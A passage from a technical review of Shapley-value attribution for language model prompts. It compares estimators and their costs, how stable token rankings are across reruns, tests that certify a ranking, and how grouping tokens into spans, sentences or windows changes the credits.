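Their own estimator, OddSHAP, fits only some of the interactions. It first trains decision trees on the scored pairs and uses a search method called ProxySPEX to find the trees' strongest interactions among odd numbers of players. It then runs a regression on the single players and those interactions, with one term for every ten calls. On the flight prompt, 2,000 calls would allow 200 terms, 49 for single players and 151 for interactions. With fewer than ten calls per player, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the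 Shapley values of the trees without correcting the trees' bias. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, this happens below 10,000 calls.

### How much the improvements save

Fumagalli and colleagues compared these estimators on eight games with known Shapley values, using about 100 calls per player. Permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of calls, so dividing it by another estimator's squared error gives roughly how many times as many calls permutation sampling would need to match that estimator. The table shows this ratio for three of the games.

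| Estimator | Film review, 14 tokens, 1,440 calls | Cancer data, 30 players, 2,281 calls | Crime data, 101 players, 11,126 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Trees without correction | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Trees with correction | 20 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 26 | 21 |

Leverage SHAP saves calls in every column. The tree surrogates are less dependable, because on the cancer data they did worse than permutation sampling even with the correction. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight games.

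Witter and colleagues found similar gains on eight tabular datasets with 40 calls per player. The average error of the whole set of credits, relative to its size, was about 3.8% for permutation sampling, 3.0% for KernelSHAP, 2.1% for Leverage SHAP and 1.2% for corrected trees. On the datasets with 30 or more players, the model under study was a random forest, which is made of decision trees, so the comparison probably favours a tree surrogate. At the smaller budgets in the study, KernelSHAP does better than the corrected trees.

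Only the first column of the table involves language. Its model is DistilBERT, a small network that classified the sentiment of film review excerpts, and 1,440 calls cover 9% of the coalitions of 14 tokens. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more players. It did very well on most of the decision-tree models, but on DistilBERT its squared error was 2.6 times that of permutation sampling. Interactions among many tokens seem to matter more in language models than in tabular ones, so gains measured on tabular data may not carry over to prompts.

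### What the query bounds guarantee

A query bound is a number of calls that is certain to be enough for a given accuracy. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) derive such bounds for the Euclidean error, the square root of the sum of all players' squared errors. They assume that the score always lies between $-C$ and $C$, and require the error to be below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

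The first bound applies to unbiased KernelSHAP, which is a different estimator from the regression described above. It is the correction formula with the surrogate set to zero, in other words a weighted average of the scores. It always has a unique answer, even after one call, but it is much noisier. On the crime data its squared error was 48 times that of Leverage SHAP. A sufficient number of calls is

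$$\frac{8C^2\,n\log n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Sampling by leverage raises the constant from 8 to 72. Adalina removes the factor $\log n$. It draws coalition sizes in proportion to $1/\sqrt{|S|(n-|S|)}$, a compromise between the two earlier schemes, and subtracts the running average of the scores from each score. A constant has Shapley values of zero, so the subtraction reduces the noise and leaves the target unchanged. Its bound is

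$$\frac{36D\,C^2\,n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{4}{\delta}$$

where $D$ is a constant that stays below $\pi^2\approx 9.9$ for the Shapley value.

The number of calls thus grows as $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ for unbiased KernelSHAP and as $n/\varepsilon^2$ for Adalina, but the constants matter more for prompts of realistic length. With 1,000 tokens, scores between −1 and 1, and a Euclidean error of at most 0.5 with 95% probability, the bound is about 820,000 calls for unbiased KernelSHAP and about 5.9 million for Adalina. Unbiased KernelSHAP with Adalina's sampling scheme, but without the running average, has a bound of about 550,000.

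Even this accuracy is modest. If the error were spread evenly, each token's credit would be off by 0.016, which is 16 times the 0.001 each token would get if a total credit of 1 were divided equally. The bounds also don't cover log-probabilities unless the analyst cuts them off at some value, because log-probabilities have no lower limit.

These bounds, like those for random orders, cover the worst case. Li and colleagues also measured Adalina's actual errors on decision-tree models with 32 to 3,072 players. Adalina performed consistently well for other ways of dividing credit, but unbiased KernelSHAP could be significantly better for the Shapley value. Someone who wants Shapley values therefore has little reason to prefer Adalina.

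Their analysis is more useful for deciding whether to pair each sampled subset with its complement. For unbiased KernelSHAP, pairing always reduces the expected squared error if the score never changes sign. Log-probabilities meet this condition because they are never positive. Log-odds, used for the flight prompt, can change sign, and pairing may then make the estimate worse.

### Budgets below one call per player

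The benchmarks by Fumagalli and colleagues, Witter and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all use more calls than players, so they don't measure the error when someone explains a 1,000-token prompt with 500 calls. Fumagalli and colleagues start at $n+1$ calls for $n$ players, and Li and colleagues use at least 20 calls per player. Witter and colleagues test 10 to 640 calls per player, which would mean at least 10,000 calls for that prompt. Theory doesn't provide this error either, because the error formula of Liu and colleagues becomes accurate only when the number of calls exceeds the number of players by a factor that grows with a power of $\log n$. They also warn that flexible surrogates can be unstable at small budgets.

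Estimators that choose their coalitions adaptively are the most promising when calls are scarce. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate, a statistical model that treats coalitions with similar members as likely to have similar scores and gives an uncertainty for every prediction. After each call, ShaplEIG picks the coalition whose score should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It was more accurate than earlier estimators at small budgets, in games of 8 to 101 players with at most 512 calls. Those games included explanations of image models but not of language models.

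The calculations between calls can take hours or days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made them up to 1,634 times faster by modelling only the odd part of the score and updating the surrogate less often. When each call took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls were enough, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than Leverage SHAP, corrected trees and OddSHAP for the same total computing time. Many language model calls take at least that long. However, an adaptive method needs earlier scores to choose the next coalitions, whereas the other estimators can send all their prompts at once.

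## Does the order of importance survive a rerun?

Readers often see an attribution as a ranked list or a heat map, so the order of the players may matter more than their exact credits. That order can be wrong even when the average error is small, because a small error can swap two players with similar credits.

Suppose two words have exact Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.08, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.03. The difference between the two estimates is 0.02 on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}\approx 0.042$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the less important word comes out ahead with probability

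$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.02}{0.042}\right)\approx 0.32$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. So the words swap places in about 32% of runs, and two separate runs disagree about them 43% of the time. Cutting the swaps to 5% takes about twelve times the calls. If the exact values were 0.10 and 0.09, it would take about 49 times the calls.

### Measuring agreement between runs

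Ranking stability is how closely two runs of the same estimator agree on the order of the players when the runs differ only in their random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Fixing the seed makes every rerun identical but doesn't improve the attribution. Retraining the explained model can also reorder the players, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show in *The Attribution Impossibility*, but then the model itself has changed.

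Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between player $i$'s ranks in the two runs, and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation between two runs is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Top-k overlap counts the players that appear among the first $k$ in both runs. For two random orders of $n$ players, the average overlap is $k^2/n$, which is about 0.5 for the top five of 49 players.

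The two measures can disagree badly. If two runs on the flight prompt differ only in the order of the top two words, the Spearman correlation is 0.9999, even though the most important word has changed. If both runs agree on the top five words and put the other 44 in random order, the correlation averages only 0.28. A low Spearman correlation may therefore come from changes in the order of irrelevant words with values near zero, so the overlap is more useful to a reader who only wants the leading words.

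### Five runs on a thousand texts

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) made the standard measurement for text in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained the predictions of two classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018. One labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the MNLI dataset). They ran every estimator with five seeds on 500 texts from each dataset and averaged the agreement between pairs of runs.

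| Estimator | Yelp: Spearman | Yelp: top-5 overlap | MNLI: Spearman | MNLI: top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

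With 200 samples, two runs on a Yelp review shared about one of their five highest-ranked tokens. Even with 8,000 samples, more than one of the five differed between runs.

Yang and colleagues label both the first and last rows with the number 25, but the samples they count are different. A KernelSHAP sample is one coalition and takes one call, whereas a permutation sample is a whole order and takes one call per token, so 25 orders take 5,000 calls for a review of 200 tokens. The running times suggest even more calls. Permutation sampling took 184 seconds per review and KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples took 123, which would mean about 12,000 calls for permutation sampling if each call took equally long. The table is therefore no evidence that permutation sampling is more stable for the same number of calls.

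Agreement between runs also gives a rough idea of accuracy. If two runs err independently around the same exact ranking, each run's correlation with that ranking is roughly the square root of the runs' correlation with each other. A single KernelSHAP run with 8,000 samples would then have a correlation of about 0.8 with the exact ranking on Yelp. The same reasoning predicts a correlation of 0.73 between that run and permutation sampling, and Yang and colleagues measured 0.70. With 200 samples, the predicted correlation is 0.37 but the measured one is 0.24, so the rule gives estimates that are too high when there are few samples.

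Stability fell as texts got longer, and the drop was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more phrases that can affect the label, so a fixed number of samples covers a smaller share of them. Longer texts also leave fewer calls per token, sometimes too few for KernelSHAP to have a unique solution.

### What carries over to current models

Models other than BERT can show the same instability, because any model can have players with similar values, and a small sample will then put them in a different order each time. The percentages, however, depend on the setup, which used small classifiers, a reference made of padding, and Captum's version of KernelSHAP. An estimator with a smaller error for the same number of calls, such as Leverage SHAP, would probably give a more stable order.

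No comparable rerun study of a current generative model appears to exist. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), repeats the BERT measurements. In 2024, Horovicz and Goldshmidt listed stability across models and input sizes as a subject for further study. Small budgets are still in use. For example, *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) gives KernelSHAP 100 evaluations per text, on BERT-type models with inputs of up to 128 tokens.

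A related result suggests that the most important tokens may stand out more clearly in larger models. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) ranks tokens by the effect of leaving each one out, then changes the text slightly and ranks them again. The two top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one) of 0.85 for Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, but only about 0.6 for BERT and RoBERTa. This method doesn't sample coalitions, so the comparison reflects the models rather than estimator noise.

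The number of calls needed for a stable ranking also depends on the game. *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) uses Shapley credit to train a model that reorders search results. In that game, a single Monte Carlo sample gave a Spearman correlation above 0.97 with a high-budget reference. Each player's contribution evidently varies little from sample to sample compared with the differences between players.

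In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) give an example of an explanation with both clear gaps and near-ties. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in Silicon Valley Bank's last annual report from 0 to 10, and divided the rating among the six headings of the risk section. Six headings form only 64 coalitions, so they scored all of them and repeated the whole calculation 30 times. The results differed between runs because the model's ratings varied.

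| Heading | Mean Shapley value | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92–4.15 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65–2.85 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 |
| Legal and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Strategic and reputational | 0.96 | 0.89–1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 |

The intervals describe averages of 30 runs, and a single run varies about 5.5 times as much. If errors are independent and bell-shaped, market risk would rank above credit risk in only about one run in a thousand, but the order of operational and legal risk would reverse in nearly half of runs. It would be reasonable to report the first two places and treat the next three as tied.

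Researchers have no common standard for how much agreement is enough. Yang and colleagues accept a Spearman correlation above 0.40, and reaching it takes thousands of model calls on the Yelp dataset. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes a Llama model's answers to multiple-choice questions, requires a median correlation of at least 0.90 between rankings of whole prompt sections and an average overlap of at least 75% among the top 20 tokens. According to the paper, passing these checks shows that the calculations agree but doesn't show that the attributions explain meaningful evidence.

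### Why a small squared error does not secure the ranking

In the two-word example, each estimate has an expected squared error of only 0.0009, yet the words swap places in a third of runs. An estimator could even do well on squared error without ranking anything. For example, if 100 tokens have small values that add up to 1, estimating each value as 0.01 is fairly close but leaves all the tokens tied.

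Yang and colleagues got a similar result with 25 samples on Yelp. The mean squared difference between two runs of KernelSHAP rounded to 0.00, the lowest figure in their comparison, but the Spearman correlation was 0.04. This is probably because Captum's solver assigns small credits when there are far more tokens than coalitions, so the credits differ little between runs even if their order changes.

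Hwang, Lee and colleagues studied the same problem in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), using tabular data about credit, income and diabetes with 8 to 16 features. They explained each case five times and compared every pair of runs. The Euclidean distance between the attributions from two runs almost never exceeded a threshold derived from randomly generated attributions. But with a transformer for tables, the set of the three most important features changed in 24% to 49% of pairs, depending on the dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, the dataset with the most changes, even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs.

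The distance test was lenient. Its threshold for Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125 by the paper's formula, while single runs were on average within 0.01 of a reference computed from all the training data. A distance of 0.01 can still reorder features whose attributions are small and close together. The order can also change when the prediction is confident. For one loan applicant with a predicted probability of bad credit of 0.94, no feature was among the top three in more than three of the five runs.

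These percentages do not apply to prompts. Three of the four datasets have at most ten features, so KernelSHAP could score every coalition. The runs differed because Hwang and colleagues filled in absent features from 100 randomly drawn rows of data. A fixed reference, such as a row of underscores, removes that source of randomness.

A further test used heart data with 278 features and 1,024 sampled coalitions, which is closer to a long prompt. Each explanation kept only ten features, as the SHAP library now does by default. Two runs shared about five of those ten, and the top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs. Both the coalitions and the background rows varied between runs, so the test does not show how much each contributed to the differences.

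### Sampling aimed at the top of the list

Squared error also ignores whether the errors of different players go together. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, show why this matters for ranking. In large samples, player $j$ wrongly overtakes player $i$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_i^2+\mathrm{SE}_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}}}\right)$$

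where $\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$ is the covariance of the two estimates. If both are too high by the same amount, their order is still right. In the two-word example, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors would reduce the swaps from 32% to 7% without changing either standard error.

Their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), is designed to produce such shared errors. It draws a coalition size uniformly from 0 to $n$, then a random coalition of that size. It removes each member in turn and adds each outsider in turn, always starting from the same coalition. One round gives one contribution per player and takes $n+1$ calls, about as many as one order.

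In the three-player game, at most one of the two copies of the fact can receive credit in any single order, so a small sample tends to give one more credit than the other. When CMCS draws the question alone, however, adding either copy produces the right answer, so both receive credit in the same round. The variance of the difference in their credit is 1/6 per round, compared with 1/3 per order.

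In experiments, CMCS had almost the same squared error as permutation sampling but identified the top players more accurately. A greedy version, which concentrates on pairs likely to be on the wrong sides of the cut-off, halved the remaining error at larger budgets. However, KernelSHAP often did about as well with the same number of calls. CMCS also selects the highest values rather than the largest effects in either direction. On the flight prompt, it would rank the final "B." last because of its strongly negative value (−1.30).

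### Tests that certify a ranking

Another approach is to keep sampling until the data support the ranking. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the leading player really beats all the others, then whether the second beats the rest, and stop at the first failure. A variant tests only which players belong to the top $k$, whatever their order. If the hardest rival to rule out is the runner-up, the winner passes when

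$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_i^2+\mathrm{SE}_j^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a wrong ranking and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.645 for a risk of 10%. The two words from the example reach only 0.47 if the estimated gap equals the true one.

Repeating this test after every batch of samples would produce too many false successes, because each repeat is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. StableSHAP discards the samples of the two players it cannot separate and draws new ones, calculating how many it needs from the observed gap. For the two words, it would draw about twelve times as many. Even if the estimated gap is correct, the new test passes only about half the time, so StableSHAP may have to repeat this step. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples and uses a stricter threshold that remains valid however often it repeats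 the test.

Both methods stayed within their guaranteed error rates whenever they finished, in tests on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features. But on four of those datasets, SPRT-SHAP reached its sample limit before it could certify the order of the top five features. With a 5% risk of error, a check of completed runs on German credit data could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

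StableSHAP needs many more model calls as prompts get longer, because it measures each player's contributions separately, using two calls per contribution. With 100 initial contributions per player, as in one of Goldwasser and Hooker's examples, it would need 9,800 calls for the flight prompt and 200,000 for a 1,000-token prompt before running the first test.

The tests also assume that errors are normally distributed and that standard errors are known, and rare contributions can violate these assumptions. If a token adds something only when 99 particular others are present, a sample of 100 contributions misses its effect in 37% of runs. The estimated standard error is then zero, so a test could rank the token too low with high confidence. When two players have equal values, like the copies in the three-player game, no number of calls can establish which comes first.

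Kolpaczki and colleagues avoid endless sampling by accepting players whose values are within a small tolerance of the cut-off. The greedy version of their method still took about 447,000 calls on average to certify the top five of 14 tokens in a sentiment classifier, with a tolerance of 0.0005 and a 1% risk of error. The average is high partly because some texts were much harder than others. Fourteen tokens form 16,384 coalitions, so scoring each coalition once would have given the exact ranking with less than a twentieth of the calls.

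### Explainers that repeat themselves

An amortised explainer is a second model trained to predict attributions directly from the text. Yang and colleagues trained one on attributions from permutation sampling with 25 orders. It explains a text in less than 50 milliseconds without calling the original model, and it gives the same ranking each time it is rerun on the same text.

The amortised explainer's ranking may still be wrong. On Yelp, its Spearman correlation with the permutation-sampling results was 0.61, better than the 0.51 of KernelSHAP with 2,000 samples. On MNLI it was 0.42, against 0.60 for KernelSHAP. Yet the explainer had the smallest squared error of any method on MNLI, smaller even than that of KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples, which had a correlation of 0.74. The explainer was trained to predict the sizes of the credits, not their order.

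Hwang and colleagues also got consistent but misleadingKey results in their tabular experiments. When they replaced the random background rows with a few representative ones chosen by clustering, the runs agreed closely. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations had a different top three features from the reference, which used all the training data.

An amortised explainer also shifts much of the computation to preparing its training data. Yang and colleagues needed about 5,000 reviews with attributions already computed to train an explainer that performed well. At 184 seconds per review, that takes about 255 hours on one graphics processor, and each new model to be explained needs its own training set. When they retrained the explainer on the same data with different seeds, the rankings had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. On film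 reviews, an explainer trained on Yelp had a correlation of only about 0.50 with permutation sampling, which suggests that an explainer for open-ended prompts would need much more varied training data.

Yang and colleagues also used the predictions as a starting point and added a few sampled orders, partly to catch rare words the explainer had missed. With five orders on Yelp, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for permutation sampling alone. This small gain requires five calls per token and makes the ranking depend on the seed again.

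## What changes when tokens are grouped?

The simplest way to cover more orders with a limited number of calls is to use fewer players. When each token is a player, one order of a 5,000-token prompt takes about 5,000 calls, so 500 calls cover a tenth of it. If the prompt has 50 paragraphs and each paragraph is one player, the same 500 calls cover ten complete orders. Each paragraph's attribution is then the average of ten contributions, with a standard error of about a third of their standard deviation. The computation needed for an exact solution falls even faster. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, calculate that replacing 50 players with five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

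Grouping also changes what the Shapley values measure, because the tokens of a paragraph are now included or removed together. The calculation leaves out coalitions that contain only part of a paragraph, which can change the values of players outside the group too.

### Orders that keep a group together

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, still gives every player its own credit. It averages a player's contributions only over orders in which each group's members join consecutively. The groups can come in any order, and so can the members within each group.

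In the three-player game, the model needs the question, c, and either of two statements of the same fact, a or b.

| Order | Player that adds 1 | Keeps a and b together | Keeps a and c together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c | yes | no |
| a, c, b | c | no | yes |
| b, a, c | c | yes | yes |
| b, c, a | c | no | yes |
| c, a, b | a | yes | yes |
| c, b, a | b | yes | no |

If a and b form a group, four orders remain. The question adds 1 in two of them and each statement adds 1 in one, so the Owen values are 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/2 for c, compared with Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. In *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Fulop (2024) works through the same game with interchangeable image features and finds the Owen values more intuitive. That preference is reasonable if the two statements are one input, since the model needs the fact as much as the question.

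If a and c form a group instead, the Owen values are 1/4 for a, 0 for b and 3/4 for c, even though a and b still play identical roles in the model's behaviour. The grouping rules out the only order in which b makes the difference, because that order separates a from c. In the remaining orders, b joins either first, when it cannot help, or last, when the answer is already correct. A reader who saw the zero without knowing the grouping would wrongly conclude that b was irrelevant.

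For $m$ groups, and a player $i$ in a group $G$ with $g$ members, the Owen value is

$$\omega_i=\sum_{T}\sum_{K\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!}\Big[v(Q_T\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup K)\Big]$$

where $T$ runs over all sets of other groups and $Q_T$ contains every player in those groups. The first fraction is the share of group orders in which exactly the groups in $T$ come before $G$. The second does the same for the members of $G$ that come before $i$.

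*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Owen value keeps the efficiency and null-player properties but not symmetry, as the zero for b illustrates. The Owen value still satisfies two weaker forms of symmetry, giving equal credit to interchangeable players in the same group and equal totals to interchangeable groups.

Grouping makes exact values feasible to compute for medium-sized prompts. If the 49 players of the flight prompt formed seven groups of seven, the number of coalitions needed would fall from $5.6\times10^{14}$ for Shapley values to 56,576 for Owen values. That is slightly more than the 50,000 calls for Mohammadi's 1,000 sampled orders.

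For a prompt of 5,000 tokens, the Owen value saves far fewer calls, because an order that keeps paragraphs together still has 5,000 steps. But an analyst interested in only one paragraph can restore each of the others as a whole. If that paragraph has 100 tokens, each order takes 101 calls, so 500 calls are almost enough for five orders.

### Groups inside groups

The Winter value extends the same rule to nested groups. If words form sentences and sentences form paragraphs, an order counts only if it keeps the words of each sentence together and the sentences of each paragraph together. Eight words in two paragraphs, each with two sentences of two words, have 40,320 possible orders. Keeping each paragraph's words together leaves 1,152, and also keeping each sentence's words together leaves 128.

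Splitting a group further does not change its total credit. A paragraph therefore receives the same credit whether it is treated as a single player, a group of words or a group of sentences, provided the other paragraphs stay the same. According to Fulop, the partition method in the SHAP library computes a form of the Winter value, although its documentation calls the results Owen values.

These restrictions also make the prompts less fragmented. When sentences are nested in paragraphs, each prompt contains at most one partial paragraph, and that paragraph contains at most one partial sentence. The prompts can still be unusual because entire paragraphs are missing from them.

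Tokens can also be grouped by grammar. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides credit for a model's response among phrases from a grammatical parse and uses Owen values to limit computation. It describes the choice of segments as a trade-off between detail and computation. As in the three-player game, the choice can also change which pieces receive credit.

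### The same flight prompts with 49, ten and five players

Mohammadi measured how grouping changes the attribute share on Qwen 3.8 27B, using 16 versions of the flight prompt with every combination of two prices and two travel times. The attribute share is the total absolute Shapley value of the two prices and two travel times, divided by the total for all players. The complete prompt and the reference stayed the same while the players changed.

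| Players | Median attribute share | Middle half of the prompts | Share if all credits were equal in size | Calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 words, values, punctuation marks and line breaks | 19.1% | 14.6–24.5% | 8.2% | 50,000 |
| Ten spans, such as "costs $200," | 40.8% | 35.8–44.1% | 40% | 1,024 |
| The four values and everything else as one player | 64.7% | 53.9–71.9% | 80% | 32 |

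Both coarser groupings raised the share on all 16 prompts. Most of the credit went to the wording of the question with 49 players, but to the flights' prices and travel times with five. Both results correctly describe the same model answering the same prompts. Other choices mattered much less. When Mohammadi kept the 49 players but changed the placeholder for absent words or the scale of the score, the median share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%.

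Part of the increase with ten spans comes from neighbouring words. The span for a travel time is "with a total travel time of 5 hours.", so any credit for "total" or "travel" now counts towards the travel time. The four spans that contain prices and travel times include 22 of the original 49 players.

With five players, each price and travel time is still a player by itself, so neighbouring words cannot explain the increase. But the credits of the other words partly cancel when those words are grouped. In Muse Glimmer's answer to one of these prompts, the "A" in the instruction had a credit of 0.44 and the "B." had −1.30. As separate players, they add 1.74 to the total size of the credits. If they formed one player and nothing else changed, its credit would be −0.86 and would add only 0.86.

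Grouping also changes how joint effects are divided. Suppose a price affects the score only when two particular words of the question are present. The price receives a third of the joint effect when all three are separate players, and half when the two words are grouped into one player. If the effect depended on nine other words instead of two, grouping those nine would raise the price's share from a tenth to half.

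A coarser grouping can also lower the share. Mohammadi constructs an example in which an attribute and two other players have a joint effect of −1. Merging the other two increases the attribute's portion of this negative effect from a third to a half, so its value falls from 2/3 to 1/2 and its share from 2/5 to 3/8. Merging the other words is guaranteed not to lower the share only if they do not interact with the attributes.

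The fourth column of the table compares the credit a price or travel time received with the credit the average other player received. With 49 players, a price or travel time received about 2.7 times as much. With ten players it received about the same, and with five about half as much. A percentage of credit therefore means little unless the reader knows how many players shared it and what each one contained.

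### Adding up token credits afterwards

An analyst can also compute credits for individual tokens and add them up for each sentence. *TokenShapley* (2025) does this for sentences of context, and it also sums the credits over all response tokens. Additivity justifies the sum over response tokens. The sum over context tokens is a reasonable summary, but it generally differs from the Shapley value of the sentence treated as one player.

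In the three-player game, the two statements have Shapley values of 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3. Grouped into one player, they receive 1/2. The difference comes from joint effects that involve three or more players. If an effect needs one word from one paragraph and nine from another, adding up the words' credits gives the paragraphs 1/10 and 9/10 of it. With paragraphs as players, each receives half. Effects that involve only two players cause no difference, since both methods split the effect equally if the players are in different groups and give all of it to one group if they are in the same group.

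Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are statistically independent and do not interact in the model. Independence matters because they fill in absent features based on the features that remain. If a fixed reference, such as a row of underscores, replaces the absent features instead, the methods agree as long as the groups do not interact.

Simulations by Jullum and colleagues with ten features mostly fit this account. In a linear model, products of two features from different groups did not create a gap between the methods. A nonlinear model did show a gap, even with independent features. Its interactions also involved only two features each, so the true gap should be zero. The observed gap is probably numerical error, because the simulations estimated every expectation from 1,000 random draws.

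They see no reason to prefer the sum of the token scores, which takes longer to compute and is not a Shapley value of the group. But a paragraph's sum has the advantage of staying the same however the analyst divides the rest of the prompt. Its credit as a single player can change with that division, so Naudot and colleagues warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. The sum avoids this problem only if there are enough calls to score every token, which is the expense grouping was meant to avoid.

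### Sentences against tokens

Fewer players should also make the ranking more stable. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested this with four BERT-family text classifiers on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They ran KernelSHAP on each text ten times with tokens as players and ten times with sentences, then used Jaccard similarity to compare the top quarter of players between runs.

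Sentence attributions were more stable in all 12 combinations of classifier and collection. Their median advantage was 62 to 67 percentage points on film reviews, 25 to 65 on medical abstracts and 12 to 36 on Wikipedia articles.

The result for film reviews is weak evidence about what happens when calls are scarce. An average review has ten sentences, which form 1,024 coalitions, and the SHAP library's default budget allowed about 2,070 calls. Scoring each coalition once would have given the exact values with about half the calls. The Wikipedia articles are a better test because they average 117 sentences, and the advantage was smaller for them.

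Zafar and colleagues also calculated sentence credits by adding up token credits. These sums were less stable than the token credits themselves in eight of the 12 combinations. The improvement therefore came from giving the estimator fewer players, so an analyst cannot get it by estimating token credits and then adding them up by sentence.

The stable rankings were less precise. When Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pieces until the predicted label changed, they had to remove 15% to 39% of the text with tokens and 50% to 65% with sentences. This is expected, since removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words. With sums of token credits, they had to remove even more, 62% to 72%.

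It is less clear whether sentences help human readers. On film reviews, people labelled 87% correctly with no highlighting, 84% with important sentences highlighted and 80% with important tokens highlighted. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%. The differences between sentences and tokens were not statistically significant after Zafar and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

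### Sliding windows

A sliding window limits the coalitions without dividing the prompt into fixed groups. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot and colleagues propose a window that covers a few neighbouring players, while everything outside it stays in the prompt. The method computes exact Shapley values within the window, moves the window along by one player and repeats. Each player's credit is its average Shapley value across the windows that contain it. The results are left-out effects when the window holds one player and ordinary Shapley values when it covers the whole prompt.

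With $n$ players and a window of $w$, this takes at most $2^w(n-w+1)$ calls. A window of three takes 376 calls on the flight prompt, or 192 if the analyst reuses the scores of coalitions that neighbouring windows share. With reuse, the same window takes about 20,000 calls for 5,000 tokens and 196 for 50 paragraphs.

The saving comes at the expense of two Shapley properties. If the sentences of the three-player game appear in the order a, b, c and the window covers two of them, the calculation is as follows:

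- With c outside the window, either statement is enough for a correct answer, so a and b receive 1/2 each.
- With a outside the window, b adds nothing and c adds 1.
- The averages are 1/2 for a, 1/4 for b and 1 for c.

These credits add up to 1.75 instead of 1, and the two interchangeable statements receive different amounts. If the question came between the statements, no window would contain both, and each would receive zero. A fact that appears twice in a long prompt can lose all its credit in the same way.

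Naudot and colleagues use a four-player game to prove that the method can give interchangeable players different values and that its values may not sum to the full group's score. Players a and b together score 1, as do b and c, all four together score 2, and every other coalition scores 0. Players a and c are interchangeable, but with a window of two, the method gives 1 to a and 3/4 to c. It also gives 1 to b and 1/2 to d, for a total of 3.25 instead of 2. The values in the published proof are smaller because it treats players outside the window as absent, contrary to the algorithm, but both failures occur either way.

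They also tested a window of three on medical prompts with GPT-4.1 mini, treating each of a patient's symptoms as a player. As the number of symptoms varied, the window's agreement with the full Shapley calculation was steadier than that of left-out effects. But these prompts listed few symptoms, and the runtime test covered only four to ten symptoms. A window of three covers a much larger share of such a list than of a long document.

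### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on how the credits will be used. A platform that pays for documents needs a credit for each document, and a developer who wants to drop misleading code snippets needs one for each snippet. Credits for whole sentences, however stable, would be too coarse to show whether the word "not" reversed an answer.

Repeated information is a good reason to group pieces of a prompt that are far apart. Suppose ten paragraphs state the same fact, and the model needs the question and any one of them. If each paragraph is a separate player, the question receives 10/11 of the credit and each paragraph 1/110. If the ten paragraphs form one player, that player receives 1/2. The small credits are appropriate for comparing the paragraphs with one another, but would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the fact mattered.

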